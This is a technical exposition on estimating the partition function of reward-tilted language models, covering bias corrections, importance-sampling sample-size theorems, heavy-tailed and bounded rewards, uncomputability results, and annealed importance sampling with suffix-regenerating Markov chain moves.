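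The mean-log estimate is useful in training. If the policy is the proposal, the estimate's expectation is β times the training objective, so it correctly measures the policy's progress, but it is a mistake to read it as log Z.

Subtracting the mean-log estimate from the log-mean-exp estimate on the same samples gives an estimate of the policy's divergence from the target. This estimate is never negative, but it has the same downward bias as log Ẑ. For the earlier policy that had nearly dropped response C, the two estimates are equal in 99 batches out of 100, so the computed divergence is zero, although the true divergence is 0.44 nats.

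### Correcting the bias with the jackknife

Nowozin showed that the bias of log-mean-exp shrinks in proportion to 1/n and proposed to remove its leading term with the jackknife, a general statistical method that compares an estimate with the same estimate on slightly fewer samples. Let T_n be the log-mean-exp estimate from all n samples, and let T_{n−1} be the average of the n estimates that each leave out one sample. If the bias is a/n for some constant a, then T_n is too low by a/n and T_{n−1} by a/(n − 1). The difference T_n − T_{n−1} is on average a/(n(n − 1)), and multiplying it by n − 1 recovers the bias. The corrected estimate is

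T_n + (n − 1)·(T_n − T_{n−1}).

The remaining bias is of order 1/n². In the example with 1,000 samples, the correction reduces the bias from 0.054 nats to less than 0.01. The random error of a single estimate at that sample size is about 0.3 nats, so the correction is useful mainly for averages over many prompts.

With eight samples, the correction raises the expected estimate only from 0.61 to 1.07, while the true value is 5.40. If the batch contains no correct answer, T_n and T_{n−1} are both 0, so the corrected estimate is also 0. If it contains one, the correction raises the estimate from 7.92 to 14.0, because leaving out the only correct answer changes the result so much.

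At n = 100 the corrected estimate is on average very close to the true value, with an expected value of 5.34, but no single batch gives anything near that. The 37% of batches with no correct answer still give 0. Another 37% have exactly one correct answer and give 9.76, although the uncorrected estimate for these batches was exactly right. Batches with two correct answers give 6.47.

### An upper estimate for residual energy-based models

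*Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) uses a related formula to bound log Z from above and below. A residual energy-based model multiplies a language model's probability for a text by exp(−E), where a second network computes the energy E from the whole text. This is a reward-tilted model with β r = −E. Deng and colleagues trained the second network to tell human text from the base model's continuations. In theory, perfect training makes Z equal to 1, but they could not assume their training was perfect, so they estimated Z for each prompt.

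They needed log Z to compute perplexity, a standard measure of how well a language model predicts human text (lower is better). The model's log-probability for a text is the base model's log-probability minus E minus log Z. An estimate of log Z that is too low therefore makes the text look too probable and the model better than it is. To guard against this, they added a second estimate,

(2n − 1)·T_n − 2(n − 1)·T_{n−1} = T_n + 2(n − 1)·(T_n − T_{n−1}).

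If the plain estimate is too low by a/n on average, doubling the jackknife correction makes it too high by a/n, so log Z lies between the expectations of the two estimates. Deng and colleagues proved that this holds for every n above some threshold, but the threshold depends on the unknown distribution of the weights, and the proof gives no way to compute it.

In the pass-or-fail example, the expected upper estimate does not exceed log Z until n is close to 50.

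| Estimate | No correct answer | One correct answer in 8 | Expected value, n = 8 | Expected value, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-mean-exp | 0 | 7.92 | 0.61 | 3.64 |
| Jackknife | 0 | 14.0 | 1.07 | 5.34 |
| Doubled correction | 0 | 20.1 | 1.53 | 7.04 |

The upper estimate can fall below log Z in a single batch even when its expectation lies above log Z. At n = 100, 37% of batches contain no correct answer, and in these batches the lower and upper estimates are both 0. The interval between them then has zero width, even though both estimates are 5.40 nats too low.

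Deng and colleagues used far more samples, drawing 100,000 continuations of 40 tokens to estimate the perplexities. On news text, their largest bidirectional network reduced the perplexity of a 12-layer base model from 17.57 to between 13.97 and 14.00. Over 40 tokens, this range is only about 0.09 nats wide in log Z. The upper estimate became very stable beyond 20,000 samples, but Deng and colleagues warn that both estimates could still be biased even as the gap between them closes.

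The estimates also agreed very closely with exact values at the last of the 40 positions, where one token remains and summing over the vocabulary of 50,096 tokens is feasible. But this is the easiest position to get right, because no long continuation is left for the samples to miss. The improvement in perplexity from 17.57 to 14.00 is probably still real, because the estimates of log Z would have to be about 9 nats too low on average to account for the whole fall. Human raters also preferred the model's continuations to the base model's.

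### Removing the bias by stopping at random

Luo and colleagues constructed an estimate whose expectation is log Z itself. It starts from the fact that the expected log-mean-exp estimate rises towards log Z as n grows. Log Z therefore equals the expected estimate from one sample, plus the expected increase from adding a second sample, plus the expected increase from a third, and so on without end. Nobody can add up infinitely many terms, so the method stops after a random number of them, K, and divides each term by the probability of getting that far:

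T_1 + Σ_{k=1}^{K} (T_{k+1} − T_k) / P(K ≥ k).

Here T_k uses the first k samples. If the method reaches a term only one time in ten, it multiplies that term by ten, so every term contributes its full value on average. Physicists and statisticians call this technique Russian roulette.

Removing the bias this way makes the variance very large. Luo and colleagues show that the typical squared increase shrinks like 1/k². The most efficient choice would be P(K ≥ k) = 1/k, but then the expected number of samples is infinite and they can prove no finite bound on the variance. Any rule with a provably finite variance makes long runs even more common, so it also needs infinite computation on average. In practice, they used 1/k for the first 80 terms and then made longer runs quickly rarer. This reduces the expected number of terms to about five, but makes the multipliers in the rare long runs even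 larger.

With the 1/k rule, about 94% of runs on the pass-or-fail problem stop before they meet a correct answer and return 0. Since the mean over all runs is 5.40 nats, the other 6% average about 96. The estimate is unbiased, but a single run per prompt usually gives a value far from 5.40, even when it doesn't return 0.

Luo and colleagues had better results in training networks, where they could average over many noisy estimates. They trained image models on handwritten digits with an average of 50 samples per estimate. The loss on test images (lower is better) was 84.40 with random stopping, 84.50 with uncorrected log-mean-exp and 84.75 with the jackknife, so removing the bias gained very little. They also had to clip very large gradients to get competitive results, which brings some bias back.

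Random stopping made a larger difference when a lower estimate improved the training objective. In one experiment, Luo and colleagues fitted a model by minimising an expression that contained the estimated log-probability. When they used log-mean-exp with few samples, training increased the downward bias instead of improving the fit, and the estimates diverged towards minus infinity. Training converged when they used random stopping.

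### Responses that no sample contains

All of these corrections are computed from the weights of the sampled responses, so none of them can account for a high-reward response that is missing from the sample. If the correct answers in the pass-or-fail example earned a reward of 2 instead of 1, log Z would be 15.4 instead of 5.40. A batch of eight wrong answers, which occurs 92% of the time, would look the same in both cases. Any formula applied to such a batch returns the same number for both cases, so it must be wrong by at least 5 nats in one of them.

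The argument holds for any set of responses that the proposal produces with small probability ε. With probability (1 − ε)^n, a batch of n samples contains none of them, so it puts no upper bound on how much they add to Z. Random stopping has the same problem, since it is unbiased only because the rare runs that find such responses return values large enough to make up for the others.

Information from outside the batch can bound the error. If the reward cannot exceed 1, then log Z cannot exceed β, which is 10 in the original example, but this bound is loose. Exact samples from the target give tighter bounds, because they contain high-reward responses in proportion to their contribution to Z.

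## How many samples does an accurate estimate need?

An accurate estimate needs roughly exp(KL(π\*‖q)) samples, where π\* is the target and q is the proposal, so each additional nat of divergence multiplies the number by about 2.7. By this rule, eight samples are enough for a divergence of 2.1 nats, a thousand for 6.9 and a million for 13.8. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, proved that this number is necessary and sufficient, up to a factor that depends on how much the log-weights vary under the target.

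### The theorem

Let ρ = π\*/q be the ratio of a response's probability under the target to its probability under the proposal. The importance weight is Z·ρ, so Ẑ/Z is the average of ρ over the samples. Under the target, log ρ has mean L = KL(π\*‖q) and standard deviation σ. If the proposal is the base model, σ is the standard deviation of βr under the target.

Suppose we draw n = exp(L + t) samples, with t ≥ 0. Writing P\* for probability under the target, the theorem states that

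E|Ẑ/Z − 1| ≤ e^(−t/4) + 2·√P\*(log ρ > L + t/2).

If instead we draw only n = exp(L − t) samples, then for any δ between 0 and 1,

P(Ẑ/Z ≥ 1 − δ) ≤ e^(−t/2) + P\*(log ρ ≤ L − t/2)/(1 − δ).

Both bounds become small when t is large and many times σ. An estimate is then accurate if it uses many more than exp(L) samples, and almost always far too low if it uses many fewer.

The threshold is sharp only if σ is much smaller than L. This happens when the reward is a sum over many nearly independent parts of a response, because L then grows in proportion to the number of parts, while σ grows only with the square root of that number. The number of samples needed for the whole response is then roughly the product of the numbers needed for each part. If a response answers two unrelated questions that would each need 3,000 samples alone, the two together need about 9 million.

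### Why the exponential of the divergence

Most of the target's probability lies on responses with log ρ near L. The proposal gives these responses about e^L times less probability than the target does, so it produces one about once in e^L draws. A smaller sample usually contains none of them, and the responses it does contain account for little of Z.

The proof for small samples uses a cut-off a = e^(L − t/2). By Markov's inequality, a single draw has ρ above a with probability at most 1/a. The chance that any of n = e^(L − t) draws has ρ above a is therefore at most n/a = e^(−t/2). If none does, the whole estimate comes from responses with ρ ≤ a. The average contribution of these responses to Ẑ/Z equals their total probability under the target, which is small if log ρ is usually close to L.

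For large samples, the proof sets aside responses with ρ above the cut-off a = e^(L + t/2). This removes a share P\*(ρ > a) from Z and, on average, the same amount from Ẑ. The remaining values of ρ are at most a and average at most 1, so their mean square is at most a. The standard deviation of their sample average is therefore at most √(a/n) = e^(−t/4). The theorem has a square root over P\* because it also covers averages of other quantities. For Z alone, the same argument gives the tighter bound e^(−t/4) + 2·P\*(log ρ > L + t/2).

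### A Gaussian example

Suppose that βr has a Gaussian distribution under the base model, with mean μ and standard deviation 4. Multiplying by exp(βr) raises the mean by the variance, 16, and leaves the standard deviation unchanged. Then, with the base model as proposal,

log Z = μ + 16/2 = μ + 8,

KL(π\*‖π0) = E_π\*[βr] − log Z = (μ + 16) − (μ + 8) = 8 nats,

CV² = e^16 − 1 ≈ 8.9 million.

The exponential of the KL divergence is about 3,000. The variance criterion, n = CV²/ε² for a relative error of ε, gives 889 million samples for an error of 10%.

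Three thousand samples are too few for an accurate estimate. A typical target response has a reward four standard deviations above the base model's mean, and only 9% of batches of 3,000 include a reward that high. The table shows how the estimate improves with sample size. For each size, it gives a reward level that half of all batches never reach and the average estimate in those batches.

| Samples | Highest reward in half of all batches, in standard deviations above the mean | Average Ẑ/Z in those batches |
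|---|---|---|
| 100 | below 2.5 | 6% |
| 3,000 | below 3.5 | 31% |
| 100,000 | below 4.3 | 64% |
| 1 million | below 4.8 | 80% |
| 10 million | below 5.3 | 90% |

With 3,000 samples, the estimate usually has the right order of magnitude. The cut-off argument, adapted to this Gaussian, guarantees an average error below 50% with about 310,000 samples and below 10% with about 61 million. These are upper bounds on the number needed, so fewer may be enough.

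The theorem's guarantee is much weaker here. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a version for partition functions that needs only L and σ, and bounds the average error by e^(−kσ/4) + 4/k when n = exp(L + kσ). To bring the bound below 50%, k must exceed 8, which here means more than e^40 samples. They warn that they did not try to find the best error bounds. Exp(KL) is therefore best treated as a rough estimate of the sample size on a log scale, and it is more accurate when the divergence is large compared with σ.

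### Why the variance asks for so many more

The variance depends on the average of ρ² under the proposal, and weighting the proposal by ρ² is equivalent to tilting it twice. In the Gaussian example, the first tilt moves the mean to four standard deviations above the base model's mean, and the second moves it to eight. Responses beyond eight standard deviations contribute half of the average of ρ², but the base model produces one only about once in 10^15 draws. A batch without them can still give an excellent estimate of Z, because they account for only 0.003% of it.

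Chatterjee and Diaconis give a similar example with coin flips. If the proposal flips 100 fair coins and the target flips 100 coins that land heads 70% of the time, exp(KL) gives about 3,700 samples, while the variance gives about 2.8 million. They became interested in the subject through a question from the computer scientist Don Knuth, who had used importance sampling to estimate the number of paths (about 1.6 × 10^24) that cross a 10-by-10 grid without visiting any point twice. His estimates fluctuated enormously as he drew more samples, but an exact count later showed that they were surprisingly accurate.

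Sanz-Alonso (2016), in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size*, argues that a small mean squared error is sufficient for success but not necessary, because it can be infinite even when errors are small with overwhelming probability. He derives lower limits on the sample size that hold however widely the log-weights vary. The idea is that weighting n samples produces a distribution over n points, and its divergence from equal weights is at most log n, which it reaches when one sample has all the weight. If the target is further than this from the proposal, the weighted samples cannot reproduce the distance. Specifically, if

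n < exp((L − δ)/(1 + ε)) / (1 + ε),

then at least half the time either Ẑ is too high by more than a fraction ε, or an estimate of L from the same samples is wrong by more than δ. With both tolerances at 0.1, the limit in the Gaussian example is about 1,200 samples.

Sanz-Alonso's corresponding limit for the variance is about 7.3 million samples. With fewer samples, the estimate that fails may be the average of ρ under the target, which equals 1 + CV², while Ẑ is still accurate. Measuring CV² reliably therefore takes about CV² samples, but estimating Z does not necessarily take that many.

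The number of samples needed depends on what the estimate is for. If Ẑ goes into an average whose mean squared error matters, the sample size should be based on CV²/ε², because rare large overestimates contribute fully to that error. Someone who wants log Z to within about a nat on most prompts can ignore these rare events and needs a sample size moderately above exp(KL). In the Gaussian example, this is tens or hundreds of thousands of samples rather than hundreds of millions.

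### When the divergence gives too small a number

For the earlier policy that had nearly dropped response C, exp(KL) underestimates the number of samples needed. KL(π\*‖π) is 2.64 nats, so exp(KL) is about 14, but the policy produces C only once in 10,000 draws on average. The mean of log ρ is low because A and B, which are easy to sample, make up 64% of the target. The theorem still holds, but σ is 4.1, which is larger than L, so the threshold is not sharp.

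Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, replace the average with a necessary and sufficient condition. They consider a sequence of estimation problems that may become harder as the sample size n changes. Applied to Z, their theorem is that Ẑ/Z converges to 1 if and only if ρ(Y)/n converges to zero, where Y is a response drawn from the target. This means nearly all of the target's probability must lie on responses with ρ much smaller than n. Response C has 36% of the target's probability and a ρ of 3,571, so n must be far above 3,571. Beh and colleagues state the result for probabilities of rare events, but their proof uses only the ratio of two distributions, so it also applies to Z.

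Their condition also implies that exp(KL) samples are not enough for a Gaussian reward, even as the tilt grows and the threshold becomes sharper on a logarithmic scale. Since log ρ has no upper limit under the target, exp(L + kσ) samples miss a fixed share of Z for any fixed k, so the margin above L has to grow faster than σ. Beh and colleagues also prove, without any assumption about the spread, that the estimate converges if log n grows faster than the KL divergence.

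However, a low divergence does not guarantee a precise estimate. Beh and colleagues study the probability p that a Gaussian vector lies beyond a distant plane. Plain sampling needs many more than 1/p samples. If the proposal is the Gaussian closest to the target in KL divergence, the divergence stays near 0.42 nats no matter how small p becomes, and the estimate converges as long as the number of samples grows, however slowly. But the importance weights have infinite variance. They conjecture that once there are enough samples for both methods to work, plain sampling may converge faster.

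### Pass-or-fail rewards

With a pass-or-fail reward, a strong tilt and the base model as proposal, the two criteria nearly agree. Passing responses all have the same weight and account for almost all of Z, so σ is close to zero. Both exp(KL) and CV² are then about 1/p for a small pass rate p. A relative error of ε requires about

n = 1/(p·ε²)

samples, which contain 1/ε² passing responses on average. An error of 10% takes about 100 passing responses, or 10,000 samples if the base model passes 1% of the time. At a pass rate of one in a million, it takes 100 million samples.

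The tilt is strong if p·e^β is much larger than 1. In the earlier case, with β = 15 and a pass rate of one in ten million, p·e^β is only 0.33. CV² is then about 607,000, but the rule gives 10 million and so overstates the required sample size by a factor of 16.

Beh and colleagues show that the expected number of passing samples must grow without limit for the estimate to converge, but that this guarantees convergence only for plain sampling. Counting passing responses is therefore not enough for other proposals, such as the stronger model in the earlier example, whose correct solutions can all have negligible weights.

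### Rewards for which Z is infinite

Z is the average of exp(βr) under the base model, and it can be infinite if very high rewards are not rare enough. Suppose the reward is never negative and exceeds t with probability e^(−t/K). Then Z = 1/(1 − βK) if β < 1/K, and Z is infinite otherwise. With the base model as proposal, the variance of the weights is already infinite once β reaches 1/(2K). At β = 0.75/K, Z is 4 and the target is only 1.6 nats from the base model, yet CV² is infinite. No finite sample size then satisfies the variance criterion, although a moderate sample size gives a useful estimate.

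*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes rewards whose probability of exceeding t falls at least as fast as exp(−(t/K)^θ), up to a constant factor. Gaussian tails have θ = 2, and exponential tails have θ = 1. If θ is below 1 and the tail is as heavy as this bound allows, Z is infinite for every positive β, so no reward-tilted distribution exists.

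The sample average is finite even when Z is infinite, so a finite estimate doesn't show that Z is finite. If θ = 1/2, K = 1 and β = 1, the reward exceeds t with probability exp(−√t). The highest of n rewards is then typically around (log n)², which is 48 for a thousand samples and 191 for a million. Since the largest weight dominates the average, the estimate of log Z rises from about 41 to about 177 nats and keeps rising with more samples.

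The maximum of the training objective is (1/β)·log Z, so if Z is infinite, policies can score arbitrarily well despite the KL penalty. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that when the reward contains heavy-tailed errors, some policies can obtain arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the base model. Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a Rényi divergence, which penalises large probability ratios more heavily. With a Rényi penalty, the optimal policy is generally no longer the exponential tilt. At order 2, the Rényi divergence of the target from the proposal is log(1 + CV²).

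It is unclear how often real reward models have such heavy tails. Zhang and colleagues list reward-model scores among the places where the problem arises, citing Kwa and colleagues. But Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors. They were concerned that future sources of reward might differ.

An upper limit r_max on the reward removes the problem, because Z is then at most exp(β·r_max). Answer checkers that return 0 or 1 already have such a limit, and developers can impose one on a reward model by clipping its scores. Capping response length also makes Z finite, because it leaves only finitely many responses, each with a finite reward. But a few extreme scores can still dominate the sum.

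### Partition functions that no program can compute

Z can also be finite but uncomputable, as Lin and McCarthy (2022) prove in *On the Uncomputability of Partition Functions In Energy-Based Sequence Models*. They start from a language model that at each step writes 0, writes 1 or stops, each with probability 1/3, so a string of m symbols has probability 3^−(m+1). They choose a computer program and add a constant k to the weight of the string that records the program's full run until it halts. If the program never halts, no such string exists.

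Checking whether a given string is the record is quick, so the weight of every string is easy to compute. But Z is 1 + k if the program halts and 1 if it runs forever, so a general method for computing Z would also determine whether any given program halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

This is a reward-tilted language model in which the record has βr = log(1 + k·3^(m+1)), so its reward grows by about 1.1 nats per symbol. Sampling from the base model produces a record of 1,000 symbols about once in 10^477 draws, and nobody can know in advance how long the record might be. A batch that doesn't contain the record is therefore no evidence that the program runs forever.

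Lin and McCarthy show that even a randomised algorithm, if it always finishes, cannot estimate Z to within a fixed factor with probability above 2/3 for every model in a sufficiently expressive family. They also construct a single model for which Z is either 1 or 2, but if the standard axioms of mathematics are consistent, no proof can establish which. For this model, nobody can prove that any proposal that generates one token at a time gives an estimate with variance below a finite bound. Their expressive families include transformers, the usual architecture of language models, but with unlimited numerical precision and strings of any length. The results concern what a method can guarantee for every possible model, and give little information about a typical reward model.

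Capping the length makes Z computable in principle, but the sum can still have far too many terms to compute. For Deng and colleagues' 40-token continuations, it has about 10^188. Lin and McCarthy add that, under a standard complexity-theory assumption, no randomised method can guarantee a good approximation for all expressive models in time polynomial in the length.

A known upper limit on the reward makes Z computable without a length cap. Lin and McCarthy prove that Z is computable whenever every weight is at most the probability some ordinary language model assigns to the same string. Dividing the tilted weights by exp(β·r_max) puts them in this form. One can sum the tilted weights, shortest strings first, until the base model's remaining probability is so small that the remaining strings would add a negligible amount to Z even if they all had the maximum reward. This requires a base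 model that finishes its responses with probability 1.

Bounded rewards also limit the number of samples needed. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the base model is the proposal, all weights lie between 1 and e^β, and CV² cannot exceed about e^β/4. At β = 15, this bound is about 817,000, so 82 million samples give a typical error of at most 10% on any prompt. Capping response length alone gives no useful limit, because a response that the base model almost never produces may have a reward high enough to make up most of Z.

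### Errors in the reward

More samples bring the estimate closer to the Z defined by the reward model, but they don't correct the reward model's errors. The responses that contribute most to Z have the highest scores relative to their probability, and high scores are more likely than average ones to be overestimates.

In the Gaussian example, suppose βr is the sum of a true value with variance 12 and an independent error with mean zero and variance 4. Tilting raises the mean of each part by its variance, so among the target's responses the true value averages 12 nats higher than under the base model, and the error averages 4 nats instead of zero. The error also raises log Z from μ + 6 to μ + 8, which makes Z about seven times too large. A test on responses from the base model would find an average error of zero.

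A low rate of false passes from an answer checker can have a similar effect. Suppose the base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts and the checker accepts one wrong answer in 1,000. Then 91% of the passes are wrong answers, and under a strong tilt Z is about 11 times too large.

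## Does raising the reward weight in small steps make estimation cheaper?

Small steps make the estimate far cheaper if good samples are available at every step, and for language models that condition is the hard part. The method crosses the distance between the base model and the target in stages. Each stage uses a tempered distribution, which has the same form as the target but a weaker tilt b, between 0 and β:

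π_b(y|x) = π0(y|x)·exp(b r(x,y)) / Z(b).

At b = 0 this is the base model, with Z(0) = 1, and at b = β it is the target, with Z(β) = Z. If we choose levels 0 = b_0 < b_1 < … < b_K = β, then Z is a product of ratios between neighbours:

Z = [Z(b_1)/Z(b_0)] · [Z(b_2)/Z(b_1)] · … · [Z(b_K)/Z(b_{K−1})].

Each ratio is an average over the lower of its two levels:

Z(b_k)/Z(b_{k−1}) = E[exp((b_k − b_{k−1})·r)], with responses drawn from π_b at b = b_{k−1}.

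One can therefore estimate every ratio by importance sampling between two similar distributions and multiply the results.

### Four steps instead of one

In the earlier Gaussian example, where βr has a standard deviation of 4 at every tilt, taking four equal steps makes the exponent of each ratio βr/4, which has a standard deviation of 1. The relative variance of each ratio is then e − 1, or about 1.7, compared with 8.9 million for a single step.

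| Equal steps | Relative variance per step | Exact samples in total for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.9 million | 889 million |
| 2 | 53.6 | 21,400 |
| 4 | 1.72 | 2,750 |
| 8 | 0.28 | 1,820 |
| Very many | close to 0 | 1,600 |

These totals assume exact, independent samples from every tempered distribution, which take a lot of computation to get. The first level is the base model, but every other level is a reward-tilted model that nobody can sample directly. At three quarters of the full tilt, a typical response has a reward three standard deviations above the base model's mean, and the base model produces a response with a reward at least that high about once in 740 draws.

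Estimating Z would still require intermediate levels even with a perfect sampler for the target alone. The average of exp(−βr) over target responses is 1/Z, but in the Gaussian example the relative variance of exp(−βr) is again 8.9 million. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) uses this argument to motivate annealing for reward-tilted diffusion models, which generate images and other data by removing noise step by step.

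### Annealed importance sampling

Neal (1998), in *Annealed Importance Sampling*, showed how to get an unbiased estimate of Z using approximate samples at the intermediate levels. His method replaces exact samples with a Markov chain, a sequence of responses in which each is a random modification of the one before. The modification, or move, at level b must preserve π_b, meaning that if a response is drawn from π_b, the modified response also has distribution π_b. One run for a reward-tilted model goes as follows.

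1. Draw a response from the base model and set the log-weight to zero.
2. Raise the tilt from b_0 to b_1 and add (b_1 − b_0)·r to the log-weight, where r is the reward of the current response.
3. Apply one or more moves that preserve the tempered distribution at b_1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each later level, until the tilt reaches β.

The average of the final weights over many independent runs estimates Z. The average of the partial weights at each level b estimates Z(b), so the same runs give the partition function for a range of tilt strengths. Neal notes that the physicist Jarzynski had independently published essentially the same method for free energies. Jarzynski's version is the molecule-pulling method mentioned earlier, in which −W/kT corresponds to the log-weight here.

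To see why the estimate is unbiased, let w be the running weight and y the current response. Suppose that at level b, for every function h of the response,

E[w·h(y)] = Z(b)·E_{π_b}[h].

This is true at the start, where w = 1 and y comes from the base model. Raising the tilt to b′ multiplies w by exp((b′ − b)·r(y)), and the left side becomes

Z(b)·E_{π_b}[exp((b′ − b)·r)·h] = Σ_y π0(y|x)·exp(b′ r(x,y))·h(y) = Z(b′)·E_{π_b′}[h].

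The equation therefore also holds at the new level. It still holds after the move at that level, because a move that preserves π_b′ leaves every average under π_b′ unchanged. Setting h = 1 at b = β gives E[w] = Z.

The proof holds even if the chain has not mixed, so its state may still depend on its starting point or not yet follow the tempered distribution. But poor mixing increases the variance of Ẑ, which tends to increase the downward bias of log Ẑ. If the moves never change the response, the final weight is exp(βr), where r is the reward of the first draw, and the method reduces to plain importance sampling from the base model.

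If every move gave a fresh exact sample, the log-weight in the Gaussian example would have variance 16/K with K levels. A single run with four levels would then have a relative variance of e⁴ − 1 = 53.6. This is worse than in the table because each run multiplies its four factors together before we average over runs. With 16 levels the relative variance is 1.7, and averaging about 170 runs gives a 10% error. Neal recommends about this many levels, so that the variance of the log-weight is about 1. If a response consists of many independent parts, doubling the number of parts doubles the number of levels needed, but squares the sample size needed with a single step.

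### What poor mixing does in practice

Neal tested the method on six-dimensional distributions with known normalising constants. The first was a single narrow Gaussian, with 200 levels and 1,000 runs. The weights had a relative variance of 1.12, and the estimate was 0.000236 with a standard error of 0.000008, against a true value of 0.000248. Halving the number of moves per level raised the relative variance to 2.18, and halving the number of levels raised it to 2.72. For the same computing time, using more levels with fewer moves at each therefore gave a lower variance.

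The second target had two peaks, and at strong tilts the moves could not cross between them. One peak held two thirds of the probability, but only 27 of the 1,000 runs ended there. Those runs received much larger weights, which compensated for their rarity, and the estimate of 0.000766 was close to the true value of 0.000744. But the relative variance was 27.6, and using two or four times as many levels hardly reduced the error.

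With only 100 runs, the chance of missing the larger peak would have been about 7%. Neal illustrated this with 100 runs that had all ended in the smaller peak. They gave an estimate of 0.000228, less than a third of the true value, with a standard error of 0.000020. Annealing helps only if the steps from the weak tilt to the strong one reach the important responses often enough. *Hamiltonian Annealed Importance Sampling for partition function estimation* (2012) likewise treats fast-mixing moves as the condition for the method to be practical.

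### Integrating the expected reward

The tempered distributions also give log Z without any exponential weights. Differentiating the logarithm of Z(b) gives

d log Z(b)/db = Σ_y π0(y|x)·r(x,y)·exp(b r(x,y)) / Z(b) = E_{π_b}[r].

Since log Z(0) = 0, integrating from 0 to β gives

log Z = ∫ E_{π_b}[r] db, with b running from 0 to β.

This is thermodynamic integration. To use it, one estimates the average reward at several levels and computes the area under the curve. In the Gaussian example, the average of βr rises linearly from μ at b = 0 to μ + 16 at b = β. The area is the average height, μ + 8, matching the earlier value of log Z.

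Averages of rewards are much less sensitive to rare large values than averages of exponentials, but the method introduces a different error by approximating the area from a few levels. The slope of the curve is the variance of the reward under π_b, so the average reward never falls as the tilt rises. Using the reward at the lower end of each step therefore makes the area too small, and using the upper end makes it too large. With four steps in the Gaussian example, these sums are μ + 6 and μ + 10. Joining the points with straight lines gives the exact value, μ + 8, because the curve is itself a straight line in this example. Other curves need more closely spaced levels where they bend most.

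If the chains in thermodynamic integration have not mixed, the average rewards are wrong, and so is the integral. More runs of the same length do not remove this error, because the method lacks the weights that would correct for it in annealed importance sampling.

### How the error grows with distance

The gain in the Gaussian example is an instance of a more general result. Chehab, Hyvärinen and Risteski (2023), in *Provable benefits of annealing for estimating normalizing constants*, compared paths from a starting distribution to a target. The most common is the geometric path, whose levels are weighted geometric means of those two distributions. For a reward-tilted model, these levels are the tempered distributions, because the geometric mean of π0 and π0·exp(βr), with weights 1 − t and t, is π0·exp(tβr).

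They prove that without intermediate levels the error is at least exponential in the squared distance between the parameters of the two ends, even for an estimator that uses samples from both. Along the geometric path, the mean squared error of log Z is at most

(L²/M)·(distance)²/N,

where N is the total number of samples. The theorem assumes that:

- both ends belong to one exponential family, which is true of reward tilts, with b as the parameter and β as the distance;
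- the variance of the reward stays between a positive number M and a finite number L at every level;
- the samples at each level are exact and independent;
- the number of levels is very large, but its square is small compared with N.

Chehab and colleagues also give an exact expression for the error in this limit, as an integral along the path. For a reward tilt with equal steps, the integral simplifies to

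β·(E_π\*[r] − E_π0[r])/N = [KL(π\*‖π0) + KL(π0‖π\*)]/N.

The number of samples thus grows with the sum of the two divergences instead of the exponential of one of them. In the Gaussian example the sum is 16, which gives the 1,600 samples in the last row of the table. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the sum is at most β, so 1,500 exact samples would be enough for a 10% error on any prompt at β = 15, whereas plain importance sampling from the base model may need up to 82 million.

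Drawing exact samples can easily take more computation than it saves. In the earlier pass-or-fail problem, with a pass rate of 1% and β = 10, the formula gives 986 samples. By thermodynamic integration, the average pass rate over the levels is log Z/β, or 54%, so about 530 of these samples must be correct answers. Finding each correct answer by drawing from the base model takes 100 attempts on average, or about 53,000 in all. Plain importance sampling reaches the same accuracy with 9,800 draws.

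An arithmetic path, which averages the two unnormalised ends instead of taking their geometric mean, still has exponential error in its basic form. Suppose Z is 3,000. A mixture that gives the target's term a weight of only 0.001 already has 75% of its probability on the target, so the first small step covers most of the distance. Chehab and colleagues show that rescaling the mixture by Z fixes this. With the best spacing and almost no overlap between the ends, the error then tends to π²/N (here π is the number 3.14), however far apart the ends are. Since Z is unknown, they propose estimating it first with the geometric path, then using that estimate to set the mixture for a second one.

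In tests on 50-dimensional Gaussians, this two-step method came close to the best possible error. But the tests used exact samples at every level, and the paper acknowledges that real chains leave a gap between theory and practice. The arithmetic path looks especially unpromising for chains on text, because each level mixes typical base responses with typical target responses and has few intermediate responses through which a chain could move from one group to the other.

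### Moves on text

Changing one token at a time seldom produces plausible text. *QUEST* (2024), a method for sampling machine translations, therefore picks a position uniformly at random, keeps everything before it and regenerates the rest with the language model. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) applies the same method to reward-tilted language models, and *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) restarts from a random prefix to sample text that must obey a grammar.

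A rule for accepting or rejecting the new response makes the move preserve π_b. This is the Metropolis–Hastings rule, and Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, derive its form for regenerated suffixes. If the old response y has length ℓ and the new one y′ has length ℓ′, the chain accepts y′ with probability

min(1, exp(b·(r(y′) − r(y)))·ℓ/ℓ′),

and otherwise keeps y. The base model's probabilities cancel, because the base model itself wrote the new suffix. The factor ℓ/ℓ′ corrects for the fact that any given position is a less likely choice in a longer response. The move needs only rewards and the ability to continue a given text, so it also works with closed models whose interface allows this.

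Acceptance falls as the rewritten part gets longer. By the time the chain reaches a strong tilt, its current response has an unusually high reward, and a fresh suffix from the base model is usually ordinary. Suppose that in the Gaussian example the reward is a sum of contributions spread evenly and independently along the response. At the full tilt, the average acceptance is then:

| Share of the response regenerated | Average acceptance |
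|---|---|
| 10% | 37% |
| 25% | 16% |
| 50% | 4.6% |
| 100% | 0.5% |

Doubling the response length at the same reward per token lowers the acceptance rate for a complete rewrite from 0.5% to 0.006%. The acceptance rate averaged over all cut positions falls from about 12% to 6%, and most accepted moves change only the end of the response.

The opening of a response therefore changes least. Dorman and colleagues explain that a uniformly chosen cut rarely falls near the beginning, and that an early cut discards almost everything that earned the high reward. Annealing partly helps, since at half the full tilt a complete rewrite in the example has a 16% chance of acceptance. But a chain that has started a mathematical solution with the wrong method may be unable to switch methods later, like Neal's runs that ended in the smaller peak.

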